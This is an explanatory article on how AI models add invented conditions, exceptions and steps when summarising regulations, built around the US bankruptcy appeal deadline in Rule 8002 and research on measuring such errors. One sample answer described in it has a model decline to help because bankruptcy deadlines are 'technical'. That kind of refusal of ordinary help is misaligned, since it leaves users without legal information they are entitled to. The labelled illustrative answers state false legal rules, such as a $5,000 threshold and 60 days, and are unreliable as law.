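# How AI models add unsupported conditions and steps to the regulations they summarise

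## What counts as adding to a rule

When large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about laws and regulations, they sometimes include an extra condition, exception, caveat or procedural step and present it as part of the law. The extra material is an *addition* if the reference text, meaning the text an evaluator checks the answer against, does not support it. Additions are easiest to see when the answer describes a *clean rule*, one whose text sets out a duty, permission or limit with few or no qualifications.

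The American deadline for appealing a bankruptcy court's decision is fairly simple. Under Rule 8002(a)(1) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure*, a notice of appeal "must be filed with the bankruptcy clerk within 14 days" after entry of the judgment, order or decree under appeal. The sentence opens with "Except as (b) and (c) provide otherwise", which refers to two later subdivisions of the same rule. This text took effect on 1 December 2024 and is still in force. Rule 8002 is not in the list of rules that changed a year later, in U.S. Courts' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), or in the U.S. Supreme Court's (2026) order adopting the changes for 1 December 2026.

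Suppose someone who has lost in bankruptcy court asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal. The answer below is an illustration; no model produced it.

> You have 14 days after entry of the judgment to file a notice of appeal if the sum in dispute is more than $5,000. If the United States is a party, you have 60 days. The time limit does not run while the parties are discussing a settlement. Before filing, you must tell the other side in writing that you plan to appeal. The notice usually goes to the bankruptcy clerk, and you must keep a date-stamped copy.

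The answer is correct up to the first comma. After that, every sentence contains at least one addition.

### The parts of a rule

To see where the extra matter goes, it helps to take the rule apart. Researchers who translate law into computer code do this routinely. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a method for turning traffic rules into the logic-programming language Prolog, has a model list who does what, under which conditions, whether the rule allows it, and any exceptions that the text explicitly states. A slightly finer division suits Rule 8002(a)(1):

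| Part | In Rule 8002(a)(1) |
|---|---|
| Who the rule binds | The party appealing, whom the sentence leaves unnamed |
| Strength of the duty | "must" |
| Act | Filing a notice of appeal with the bankruptcy clerk, within 14 days |
| Trigger | Entry of the judgment, order or decree |
| Conditions | None |
| Exceptions | Subdivision (b), on certain motions after judgment; subdivision (c), on inmates |
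| Procedure | Nothing beyond the filing itself; Rule 8003 covers form, attachments and fee |

A clean rule has empty or nearly empty slots, and an addition typically fills one of them. But some slots can legitimately be filled without changing the rule. A person who reads "Do not cross a solid white line" assumes a driver and a second lane, and the rule stays the same. Similarly, an answer can name the appellant as the one who must file under Rule 8002(a)(1) without changing that rule.

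The two exceptions are narrow. Under subdivision (b), if a party files a timely motion of one of four kinds, such as a motion for a new trial, the time to appeal runs for all parties from the order that disposes of the last such motion. Under (c), an inmate's notice is on time if the inmate deposits it in the institution's internal mail by the last day, with proof of the deposit and prepaid postage. Subdivision (d) also lets the court extend the deadline in some circumstances.

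An answer that mentions such an extension goes beyond the sentence in (a)(1) but stays within Rule 8002. An evaluator who checked it against only that sentence would count a correct detail as an addition. Evaluators therefore have to choose the reference text before they count additions. For a question about what the law requires, it should be the *primary source*, which is the official text in the version in force.

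### Kinds of addition

The $5,000 threshold is an *invented condition* that narrows the group of people who can use the rule. Neither Rule 8002 nor Rule 8003, which governs how to take an appeal as of right, contains a minimum amount.

The pause for settlement talks is an *invented exception*, a circumstance in which the rule supposedly stops applying. Subdivision (b) lists the motions that affect the deadline, and settlement talks are not among them. The letter to the other side is an *invented step*. Under Rule 8003, the bankruptcy clerk serves the notice of appeal on the other parties, so the appellant does not have to notify them. Under the same rule, an appeal filed on time is still valid if the appellant fails to take some other step, although the court may respond to the failure, even by dismissing the appeal.

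The constructed answer includes a *recommendation restated as a duty*. Keeping a date-stamped copy is good practice, but the word "must" presents it as a legal requirement.

The 60 days are a *provision carried over from another rule*. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), which reproduces the federal appellate rules, a party to a civil case in a district court has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the parties include the United States, one of its agencies or, in certain cases, one of its officers. The provision is genuine and current, but it does not govern an appeal from a bankruptcy court to a district court. The carried-over text can be as short as two words. Rule 4 allows extensions for "excusable neglect or good cause", but a party who asks late under Rule 8002(d) has to show excusable neglect. An answer that offered "good cause" to the late bankruptcy appellant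 would wrongly apply Rule 4's easier test.

The remaining word is "usually", in the clause about the bankruptcy clerk. It is a *hedge that implies an unstated exception*, because it suggests that the notice sometimes belongs with another office. But Rule 8003 permits an appeal as of right "only by filing a notice of appeal with the bankruptcy clerk". (Rule 8002 protects a notice filed in the wrong court by mistake, but that does not make the wrong court an alternative.) If the answer had put "generally" before "14 days", the hedge would have been fair shorthand for the exceptions in Rule 8002(b) and (c). Whether a hedge adds to a rule therefore depends on what it qualifies. Legal drafters are also wary of small words. The committee note in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure* explains that readers presume different words to have different meanings,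 and that redundant intensifiers can "create negative implications for other rules".

Several of these kinds of addition appear in real output. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts reviewed if-then rules that a customised version of ChatGPT-5 had drawn from Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. The model inserted the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which is not in the source text, into a sub-rule about legal obligations. It narrowed "vital interest" to interests essential for life or physical integrity, which excluded others, such as property, that the experts thought the term could cover. It also made the rule on processing necessary for a contract require compliance with the general principles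 in Article 5.

The Article 5 condition is true because the principles in that article apply to all processing under the GDPR. The experts objected because the model had attached it to only some of the rules on processing, when it belongs with all of them. The prompt had told the model to find related articles and merge them into one detailed rule, so the model was partly following instructions when it carried conditions over. The review covered one densely cross-referenced article and gives no error rates. It shows that a capable model makes these kinds of additions, but provides little evidence of how often they occur in rules with few cross-references.

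### Neighbouring errors

An answer that gave the bankruptcy appellant 30 days would be a *contradiction*, because the text gives a different number. A *fabricated citation* is a reference to an authority that does not exist. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed non-existent judgments that ChatGPT had generated. An addition may have no citation, or a real one that does not support it, so checking that the cited source exists will not catch it.

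*Omission* is the opposite error, in which the answer leaves out a condition or exception that the text contains. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer that says yes and cites the 30-day rule omits the 60-day period for cases that involve a federal agency. The constructed answer about Rule 8002 is wrong because it includes that same provision, so a model cannot avoid both errors by always giving more detail or always giving less.

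*Strengthening* makes a rule firmer or broader than its text. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, had models answer three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts, and found that they turned "most programmes require 6.5" (an English test score) into a flat statement that the score needed is 6.5. This drops a qualifier without introducing a new subject. Mohammadi gives strengthening and new facts the same verdict, which applies when a model answers a part from the material but attaches an unsupported claim. A study of clean rules needs to count the two separately to show which way a model errs, because strengthening often removes qualifications from a text, while additions to a clean rule usually supply qualifications that it lacks. The distinction is small for duties. If official guidance contains "should" and the answer has "must",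 the model has strengthened the text. If the "should" came from general prudence, as with the date-stamped copy, the duty is an addition.

*Advice* that makes no claim about the rule is none of these. "File early in case the website fails" does not change the 14 days. Mohammadi likewise instructed the model that graded the answers not to count advice or a suggested next step as a claim unless it states a fact, and not to count a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. The model was to count an added claim even when it is true, because the test is whether the reference material supports it. It was also to count hedged claims, such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X".

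Legal texts also support claims they do not state outright. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose the label "inferential support" for claims that follow from a text through its definitions, cross-references or exceptions, and such claims are not additions. They use "no address" for a source that discusses the topic but not the specific point, which fits the $5,000 threshold. Their label for a source that does not legally apply is "out of scope", which fits the 60 days. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) includes the change from an unconditional rule to a conditional one in a scheme of five error types.

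This refines an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defined a hallucination in a machine-written summary as any span that the input document did not support. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresented material from the document, and an *extrinsic* one introduced material that was not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) drew the contrast more sharply, defining intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as something the source cannot verify. By that definition, most additions are extrinsic. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination more narrowly, also requiring that no accessible knowledge source can verify the claim. Read literally, that definition would not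 cover the 60 days, since anyone can verify them in the appellate rules.

Additions to rules are hard to classify as either intrinsic (contradicting the source) or extrinsic (going beyond it). The added exception for settlement talks looks extrinsic because Rule 8002 does not mention them. But the rule's deadline covers every appeal outside its listed exceptions, so the added exception contradicts the rule by implication. The classification can also depend on the reference text. An answer that says the judge may shorten the 14 days for urgent cases goes beyond Rule 8002, which has no provision on the subject, but directly contradicts Rule 9006, which forbids courts to reduce that period.

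### Where the model gets its material

A language model can summarise a rule from memory alone, using patterns learned in training. It may then reproduce Rule 8002 exactly, or blend it with a related rule such as Rule 4. A user can instead paste the rule into the question, which gives the model a text to copy and the evaluator an obvious text to check the answer against. Software can also search for relevant documents and pass them to the model with the question, which is called *retrieval*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, scores these three situations separately as Parametric, Grounding and Search, and has a fourth test, Multimodal.

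Models can draw on memory even when they are given the text. In Mohammadi's tests, models with reference material still filled many of its gaps from their own knowledge, unless the prompt told them to stay within it. Retrieval can also introduce errors, because the documents it finds may be secondary sources, such as a law firm's or a software vendor's description of a rule. If that description already contains an extra step, a model can repeat it accurately and still misstate the law. Explaining an addition therefore requires knowing which documents, if any, the model had.

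### What an addition costs

Taranukhin and Shwartz call a claim consequential if its truth or falsity would plausibly change what a user does, and they put deadlines and eligibility in their highest risk tier. The additions in the constructed answer differ a good deal by that test. The letter and the date-stamped copy waste some effort, and a firm that builds such steps into its procedures will keep paying for work that nobody requires. The threshold does more harm. A creditor with $3,000 at stake who believes the threshold is real will not appeal, and because no official ever turns the creditor away, nobody has a refusal to query.

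Additions that loosen the rule are the most dangerous for an appellant. A party who trusted the 60 days and filed on day 50 would be too late even to request an extension. Under Rule 8002(d), a party who misses the deadline has 21 more days, until day 35, to make that request and must show excusable neglect. For some decisions, including an order that confirms a bankruptcy plan, the court cannot extend the time.

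## How an answer is checked against the published text

To count the additions in an answer, an evaluator needs a dated copy of the law and a list of the answer's separate claims. The evaluator labels each claim by whether the relevant passage supports it, searches the rest of the law for support for claims the passage does not cover, groups the remaining unsupported claims by type, and notes what the answer left out. No standard protocol covers all these steps, but researchers have used or proposed each one.

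### Choosing the text

The evaluator starts with the official version in force on the date of the question. Justia's *Rule 8002. Time for Filing Notice of Appeal* (1994) gives appellants 10 days, while *Rule 8002. Time for Filing Notice of Appeal* (2011), from the federal government's printer, GPO, gives them 14. An evaluator who used the older copy today would mark the correct deadline as wrong.

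Changes to neighbouring rules can also affect the answer. The U.S. Supreme Court's order for 1 December 2026 did not amend Rule 8002, but it did amend Rule 9006, which limits a court's power to extend or reduce the time to appeal. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that test-makers store or identify the version of each source that was current at the date of the question. After the law changes, the old question can still test whether a model applies the law of the right date.

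Evaluators also differ in how much of the law they check an answer against. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests models on tax law by giving them an excerpt from a statute and telling them to treat it as "complete and controlling for this task". Mohammadi treated short summaries of rules as authoritative and did not test whether they were true. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) draws about 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website.

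GOV.UK pages are official, but they explain the law in simple English. If a page leaves out a condition that is in an Act, an answer that includes the condition will appear to have added it. Some of the benchmark's expected answers may also contain additions, because a language model wrote them and human annotators reviewed only a sample of 100.

Even an excerpt from the statute itself can lack text needed to interpret it. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of questions on Canadian federal law and had to split long acts at their Part headings. Because a provision in one piece may depend on a definition in another, they let the model that wrote the questions decline an excerpt that relied too heavily on missing material.

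### Splitting the answer into claims

A single sentence can contain a correct deadline and an invented condition, so evaluators usually check smaller units. The best-known method, FActScore (Min et al., 2023), breaks a long answer into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check separately, and has people or a model compare each one with a body of knowledge. Majithia and colleagues adapted FActScore for their benchmark.

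An evaluator can easily lose a condition when splitting an answer into separate claims. For example, a model might write "You have 14 days to appeal if the sum in dispute is more than $5,000" when the regulation sets the deadline but no threshold. If the evaluator records only "You have 14 days to appeal", the invented threshold is never checked. Keeping the sentence whole gives the correct deadline and the invented threshold a single label. The threshold needs its own entry, such as "Only disputes over $5,000 qualify for an appeal".

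Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to extract only consequential claims, because legal answers also contain background, caveats and practical tips. Under their guidelines, a statement about a deadline or filing step counts if it gives a date, a trigger, a court, a required form or a step such as notifying the other side. A remark that deadlines vary and the reader should check local rules usually does not count.

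Without such a boundary, a checker can flag harmless text. Mohammadi ran RAGAS, a standard measure of whether an answer stays within its source, on 20 hand-labelled answers. All 20 scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. RAGAS treats everything the source does not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on figures in the source and the sentence "I don't have that information".

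### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the following answer to a question about Rule 8002(a)(1). Like the earlier one, it is an illustration.

> To appeal, you must file a notice of appeal with the bankruptcy clerk within 14 days of entry of the judgment, order or decree. A notice filed after the judge announces the decision but before its entry counts as filed on the date of entry. If another party appeals in time, you have at least 14 days from that party's filing. The judge can shorten the period in urgent cases. You can appeal only if more than $5,000 is in dispute.

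Each of the eight sentences makes one claim. The evaluator labels a claim *supported* if the text states or implies it, *contradicted* if the text rules it out, and *absent* if the text does neither. The labels depend on how much of the law the evaluator reads:

| Claim | Rule 8002(a)(1) alone | All of Rule 8002 | All the bankruptcy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must file a notice of appeal | Supported | Supported | Supported |
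| It goes to the bankruptcy clerk | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| You have 14 days | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The time runs from entry | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| An early notice counts from entry | Absent | Supported by (a)(2) | Supported |
| Another party's appeal gives you at least 14 days | Absent | Supported by (a)(3) | Supported |
| The judge can shorten the period | Absent | Absent | Contradicted by Rule 9006 |
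| More than $5,000 must be in dispute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Additions** | **4 of 8 (50%)** | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **2 of 8 (25%)** |

Half the claims count as additions when the evaluator reads only the paragraph, and a quarter do when the evaluator reads the whole rule. Reading further does not change the count here, but it changes the label on the judge's power to shorten the period. Of the two remaining additions, the evaluator can then classify the urgent-case power as an invented exception to the 14 days and the $5,000 threshold as an invented condition.

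An evaluator sometimes has to search beyond the rules. If the answer had called the deadline "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late appeal, the evaluator would not find that claim in Rule 8002. But 600 Camp's *Bankruptcy appeals. 14 days* (2014), a legal blog post, describes a December 2013 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit treated the deadline as jurisdictional. The court relied on the statute governing bankruptcy appeals, which requires the appellant to file within the rule's time limit. The claim therefore had support in that circuit at that time.

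The percentages also depend on how the answer is split into claims. An evaluator who combined the first four claims into one ("You must file a notice of appeal with the bankruptcy clerk within 14 days of entry") would have five claims, and the same two additions would make up 40% of the claims instead of 25%. The number of additions per answer varies less with the split than the percentage does, and it helps to report both.

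### Counting what the answer leaves out

The worked answer also omits both exceptions that Rule 8002(a)(1) refers to. If the evaluator's checklist has the four supported points from the paragraph plus these two exceptions, the answer covers four of six. A score based only on additions would rank the answer "You have 14 days" above the worked answer, because it adds nothing, even though it covers only one of the six points.

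Taranukhin and Shwartz calculate *claim recall*, the share of expected claims that appear in the answer. Some benchmarks combine support and coverage in a single score called F1@K, or measure verbosity separately.

*RIRAG* (2024) introduced RePASs, a score for answers to questions about financial regulation. A language model trained to compare pairs of sentences estimates how likely each source sentence is to imply or contradict each answer sentence. For each answer sentence, RePASs keeps the highest probability of implication and the highest probability of contradiction, then averages each over the whole answer. It also identifies the obligations in the source and checks whether the answer covers them.

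An invented step would probably lower the average entailment score without raising the average contradiction score, because the source does not mention the step. The coverage score also has a weakness, because an answer could satisfy it by copying out one obligation after another. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), an entry in a competition that used RePASs, refers to this approach in its subtitle, "Is obligation concatenation really all you need?"

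In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error. They had a judge model (a language model that grades answers and makes mistakes of its own) label legal answers separately for faithfulness to the retrieved documents, correctness and completeness. An answer is complete if it contains the essential rule, condition, exception or qualification behind its conclusion. But each label applies to a whole answer. If the main conclusion is supported and a secondary claim is not, the answer is labelled "partially supported", regardless of how many additions it contains.

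A bias towards brevity is worth watching for. When Franzone and colleagues had ordinary language models choose between pairs of answers in a general benchmark, most of the models favoured the shorter one. The models were better at recognising concise answers than complete ones.

### When going beyond the provision is right

One objection to counting additions is that a single provision is rarely the whole law, and an addition may be correct and useful. In the worked answer, the sentence about another party's appeal could save the appeal of a reader who believes the time has run out. In the earlier example, the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs asked about a 30-day limit but needed to know about the 60-day one. An evaluator who checked either answer against only one paragraph of the published text would penalise its most helpful sentence.

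The objection holds for the 50% figure, which reflects the narrow reference text as much as the quality of the answer. It does not apply to the $5,000 threshold, which has no support at any level. Evaluators can answer most of the objection by choosing a reference text that fits the question and stating which text they chose. To test whether a model stays within a document, they can check the answer against that document alone, provided they tell the model to use nothing else, as the tax-law prompt does. They need the whole rule, its cross-references and any other authority that governs the question to test whether an answer is right about the law.

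Researchers can also publish both figures. In the example, the count fell from four additions to two because half the material from outside the paragraph was genuine law. Rates from studies that use different reference texts are not comparable, even if both are called an "unsupported claim rate".

Using a broad reference text has drawbacks. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that an annotator needs 10 to 20 minutes per question to mark the claims and link them to sources in a narrow field. Legal review can add 20 to 40 minutes for difficult questions. A stored collection of law may also lack an authority that the model validly relied on, so a correct claim looks like an addition. A true claim can also be misplaced. For example, ChatGPT-5 attached an Article 5 condition to only some of the GDPR's grounds for processing data. A search for supporting law would find that condition and could miss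 the error.

### Judging claims by their legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz have proposed a fuller test, in which a governing authority must *warrant* each consequential claim. The source must exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant place and circumstances, be current, and have the legal status the answer gives it. A court ruling, an agency's FAQ and a blog post can all be real and relevant but carry different legal weight.

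Annotators give each claim one of seven labels. The bankruptcy deadline can illustrate most of them:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the facts meet its conditions | The deadline is 14 days after entry |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from a definition, cross-reference or exception | A notice that reaches the district court by mistake on day 14 is on time |
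| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | The court can extend the deadline (it cannot for some decisions) |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | The judge can shorten the period |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not this point | More than $5,000 must be in dispute |
| Out of scope | The source does not legally apply | The appellant has 60 days if the United States is a party |
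| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the point | A new reading of the rule on which courts disagree |

In one example, a user asks whether the deadline in Rule 8002 is jurisdictional, meaning that a court must dismiss a late appeal. The first sample answer is yes, with a citation to the rule. The citation is real and on topic, so it passes a check for fabricated or irrelevant sources. It fails the warrant test because the rule sets a deadline but does not establish that the deadline is jurisdictional. A better answer is that it depends on the governing statute and the relevant circuit's decisions. A "yes" limited to the Fifth Circuit and citing that circuit's decision would have had much firmer support.

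In another sample answer, the model calls bankruptcy deadlines technical and declines to help. The answer contains no unsupported claim, but it fails a separate test of whether the response suits the question. This second test matters because a model can avoid adding unsupported conditions and steps by refusing to answer.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on 18 answers, three for each of six questions. All 18 passed the checks that their sources existed and were on topic, but five of the six answers that simply applied a familiar rule failed the warrant test. The researchers wrote the answers themselves to separate the tests, so the result shows that the labels can pick out different failures, but not how often real models fail.

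The warrant test also covers claims that have no citation, because the evaluator records each one and marks its authority as missing. Even an exact quotation gives limited assurance. Xu and colleagues accept a quotation if it matches the act apart from minor formatting changes, or if it joins fragments that each appear in the act. This check catches many invented quotations. When they withheld the act from their small legal model, only 16.8% of its quotations were traceable to the text, compared with 80.2% when the model had the act. But they note that a match does not show that the reasoning built on the quotation is sound. Joined fragments could also leave out a condition between them.

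Finally, the proposal accounts for harm with a weighted error rate, which divides the total weight of the unsupported, overbroad and out-of-scope claims by the total weight of all claims. Suppose the eight claims in the worked answer each have a weight of 3, and a ninth claim, an invented duty to keep a date-stamped copy, has a weight of 1. The unweighted error rate is three in nine, or 33%, and the weighted rate is 7 in 25, or 28%. A stricter rule gives the whole response a suitability score of zero if it presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility condition as settled law. The worked answer would score zero for its $5,000 threshold alone.

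### Questions that expose additions

One direct way to look for additions is to ask a model about an exception, threshold or deadline that does not exist and check whether it says there is none. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) used such "trap" questions to test three freely available models on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models had to name the article that governed a given matter, but for 18 of the 60 questions on each law, no such article existed. Some traps concerned an invented five-year limit on keeping data or an invented fixed compensation of 500 euros. The prompt always allowed the reply "no such article", so no question forced a model to invent one.

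The models correctly declined to name an article in 89.3% of their replies to the GDPR traps, but in only 50% of their replies to the Saudi ones. They did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi implementing regulations but not in the law itself. In six of nine replies, they attached the deadline to an article of the law, which resembles carrying a provision over from another rule. Alrajeh scored the article numbers but not the content of the rules, so a model that named the right article and then added a condition to it would have passed.

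A trap question can also lead the model. In Alrajeh's tests, models agreed with a false statement about an article's subject in 19.2% of 52 replies. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that models answered everyday questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. So if a model supplies an exception when a user asks for one, it may only be going along with the user. A good test therefore also includes a neutral question, such as "What does this rule require?", to show whether the model adds the exception unprompted.

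It also needs rules that do have conditions. As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to pair clean rules with qualified ones and count the additions to each. A pair might look like this:

- A permit holder must report a spill within 24 hours.
- A permit holder must report a spill of more than 50 litres within 24 hours.

The evaluator gives the model one of two rules at a time and asks when a permit holder must report a spill. Only the second rule sets a minimum volume, so the evaluator marks a minimum as an addition in an answer about the first rule and a missing minimum as an omission in an answer about the second. A model that always mentions a minimum, or never does, will therefore fail on one of the rules.

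Apart from the difference being tested, the rules in a pair should be as alike as possible. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a detector very easily separated the answerable and unanswerable questions in one well-known set, largely because the two groups also differed in genre and vocabulary. The signal was only moderate on questions from a single online forum.

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) comes close to a paired design, with 80 scenarios that test a profession's default rule and 24 that test a recognised exception. In some of the exception scenarios, the conditions for the exception are not met, so a model can wrongly invoke it ("over-triggering"). In the main experiment, the actions recommended by 12 models matched professional standards 95.9% of the time on average, but a model can recommend the right action and still misstate the rule behind it. In a separate experiment,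 raising or lowering the stakes made an average difference of 10.3 percentage points even though the professional rule stayed the same, so paired scenarios should also have the same stakes.

The qualified rule should be simple too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models answered all 43 questions correctly on one set of fairly straightforward immigration rules, but failed on rules with exceptions inside exceptions. If the qualified rule in a pair were that complex, a wrong answer might only show that the model failed to follow the logic. The paper also includes an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. With an invented statute, the evaluator writes the whole law, so no other provision can justify an extra condition. Invented rules are less useful for testing what a model has learned about real ones.

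Mohammadi's tests suggest two further refinements. The supplied material should make an unsupported conclusion tempting. In one case, it stated that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge but not what the payment covers, so the model could easily add that healthcare is then free. Evaluators should also repeat each question on different days. With the models set to give their most predictable output, nine of ten runs of one case on a single day earned the same verdicts, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer.

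## Experiments in which the model is given the rule

A model's task is easiest when the prompt contains the rule, because the model does not have to remember it or search for it. Models still add unsupported claims in this setting. In the experiment that measured these additions most directly, two small models attached an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the points they could have answered from the text alone. A short instruction removed most of those claims.

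### Reference material that covers part of a question

Mohammadi ran an experiment in November 2026 to see what models do when their reference material answers only part of a question. It has five scenarios, each with one three-part question. In one, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. The others concern the cost of a master's degree, the rights of a student's family, a tool that applies for jobs automatically, and university entry requirements.

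Each question came with six versions of the reference material. Three versions covered one part of the question, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. That made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The two models were Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. Each model answered every case five times.

A judge model then assessed each part of each answer separately. For parts the material covered, it distinguished correct answers that stayed within the material from correct answers that added an unsupported claim. The second verdict is the closest measure in this section to a count of additions, because the model has the rule, restates it correctly and then adds to it. For parts the material didn't cover, the judge recorded whether the model made any claim.

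The default prompt told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that their reference material followed. In a second run, Mohammadi told the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question the material did not cover.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
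| Uncovered parts with a claim anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts without an answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction cut Haiku's added claims from about 60 to about five in 250 covered parts. The estimates are rough because there are only 30 cases. The 95% interval for the default rate is 15% to 35% for Haiku and 18% to 35% for Llama. With the instruction, the upper limits are 5% for Haiku and 12% for Llama, so the fall is much larger than the uncertainty.

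The instruction caused Llama to leave unanswered 7% of the parts that the material did cover. It did not have this effect on Haiku, so at least one model could stay within the text without answering less of the question.

The default rates describe what a model does without instructions on how to use the material. This is realistic because a person who pastes a regulation into a chatbot and asks what it requires may well give no further instruction. However, the rates do not measure how often the models misstated the law, because some of the added claims are true. A model that confirmed the surcharge and added its correct current amount would have received the same verdict as one that invented an exemption.

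The topic also seems to matter. Under the default prompt, Haiku made claims about 40% of the uncovered parts in questions on family rights and 97% of those in questions on job applications. Each percentage is based on only about 40 parts, and both measure claims about gaps in the material, so they are only weak evidence of where models would most often add to a stated rule.

### What the instruction did not remove

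Once given the instruction, the models rarely introduced new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material, often by reducing it to a yes or no. For example, the material on job applications stated that "many job sites prohibit bots", and a model shortened this to "No". A reader whose job site allows automated applications would wrongly conclude that it does not.

In another case, the model added a requirement by strengthening the rule. The material required "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", and the model answered "you need explicit consent". This turned one of several options into the only one, so an organisation that could rely on a contract under the original wording would have to obtain consent too.

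The word "explicit" is also new. It may have come from elsewhere in data-protection law, since the GDPR requires explicit consent in some situations, such as when an organisation relies on consent to process health data. If so, the answer both strengthens the rule and adds a requirement from another one.

The instruction to answer only from the material was better at preventing new facts than strengthened claims, which makes sense because a strengthened claim does come from the material. A prompt meant to prevent strengthening would probably have to address the wording directly, for instance by telling the model to keep words like "many", "may" and "such as". Mohammadi did not test such a prompt.

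The instructed rates in the table are probably too low, since a stronger judge model put them at 17% and 19%. The experiment also relied on one person to write the cases, the reference material and the marking rules. It tested only two models, neither of them among the strongest available in late 2026, and one of them was also the judge. The results do not separate plain statements from qualified ones, so they cannot show whether models add more to plain rules.

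### Errors in the conditions of long regulations

Mohammadi gave the models short packages of text, but real regulations can run to hundreds of pages. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published DetailBench, a benchmark that tests whether models preserve the details of a rule when they read long documents. A model receives one to fifteen documents and a compliance question, such as whether a hydrogen storage facility operating at 75 megapascals (MPa) meets the relevant standards. It must list the requirements and support them with quotations.

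The benchmark represents each requirement as a set of five details:

$$c = (b, u, \sigma, \ell, \phi)$$

Here $b$ is the threshold, $u$ the unit, $\sigma$ the scope, $\ell$ the strength of the obligation and $\phi$ the conditions. In the made-up rule "Stationary tanks shall not exceed 70 MPa when staff are on site", $b$ is 70, $u$ is MPa, $\sigma$ is stationary tanks, $\ell$ is "shall not" and $\phi$ is that staff are on site. In a clean rule, $\phi$ is empty, and a condition invented by the model would fill it.

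The main measure is the Detail Error Rate (DER), the share of all details that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} e_{ik}}{\sum_{i} K_i}$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of details in test question $i$, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the model gets detail $k$ of that question wrong and 0 otherwise. If a question has four requirements with five details each and the model gets three details wrong, the rate for that question is 3 in 20, or 15%.

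Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, got 26% of the conditions wrong. Its error rates for the other four details ranged from 24% for scope to 34% for units. The 26% combines conditions that the model dropped, altered or invented, but in the examples of condition errors that Liu and colleagues give, the model drops the condition. In one, a standard requires certification only above 50 MPa, and the model applies the requirement to operators in general. The 26% may therefore be mostly omissions, and it cannot be used as the rate at which the model adds conditions.

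The scoring method can also miss an addition, because it accepts a condition if the wording overlaps enough with the annotators' version. It measures the overlap with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's wording that appears in the annotators' version with the share of the annotators' wording that appears in the model's version. A score of 0.8 or more counts as a match, and people review scores between 0.7 and 0.9.

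Suppose the correct condition is "when an operator stores hydrogen at pressures above 50 MPa", which has ten words. The model writes "when an operator stores hydrogen in cylinders at pressures above 50 MPa". All ten original words are there, and ten of the model's twelve words are correct. If each word counts as one unit, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{10}{12} \times \frac{10}{10}}{\frac{10}{12} + \frac{10}{10}} = \frac{20}{22} \approx 0.91$$

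The method would accept this answer without human review, even though the model has limited the rule to cylinders.

### Longer documents and older models

Qwen2.5-7B's overall error rate rose with input length, from 22% for inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to 29% for 16,000 to 32,000 and 36% for 32,000 to 64,000. Part of the last increase may be because the longest inputs exceeded the model's capacity, which Liu and colleagues list as 32,000 tokens. Longer inputs also contained more documents, up to fifteen rather than at most three, which gave the model more provisions to confuse. A question about one short rule involves far less text than even the shortest of these inputs.

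In the hydrogen example, the model reported a legal limit of 75 MPa, but the limit in the standard was 70 MPa. The model took the 75 from the user's question, which gave it as the facility's operating pressure. A model could invent a condition in the same way, by writing a circumstance from the user's question into the rule.

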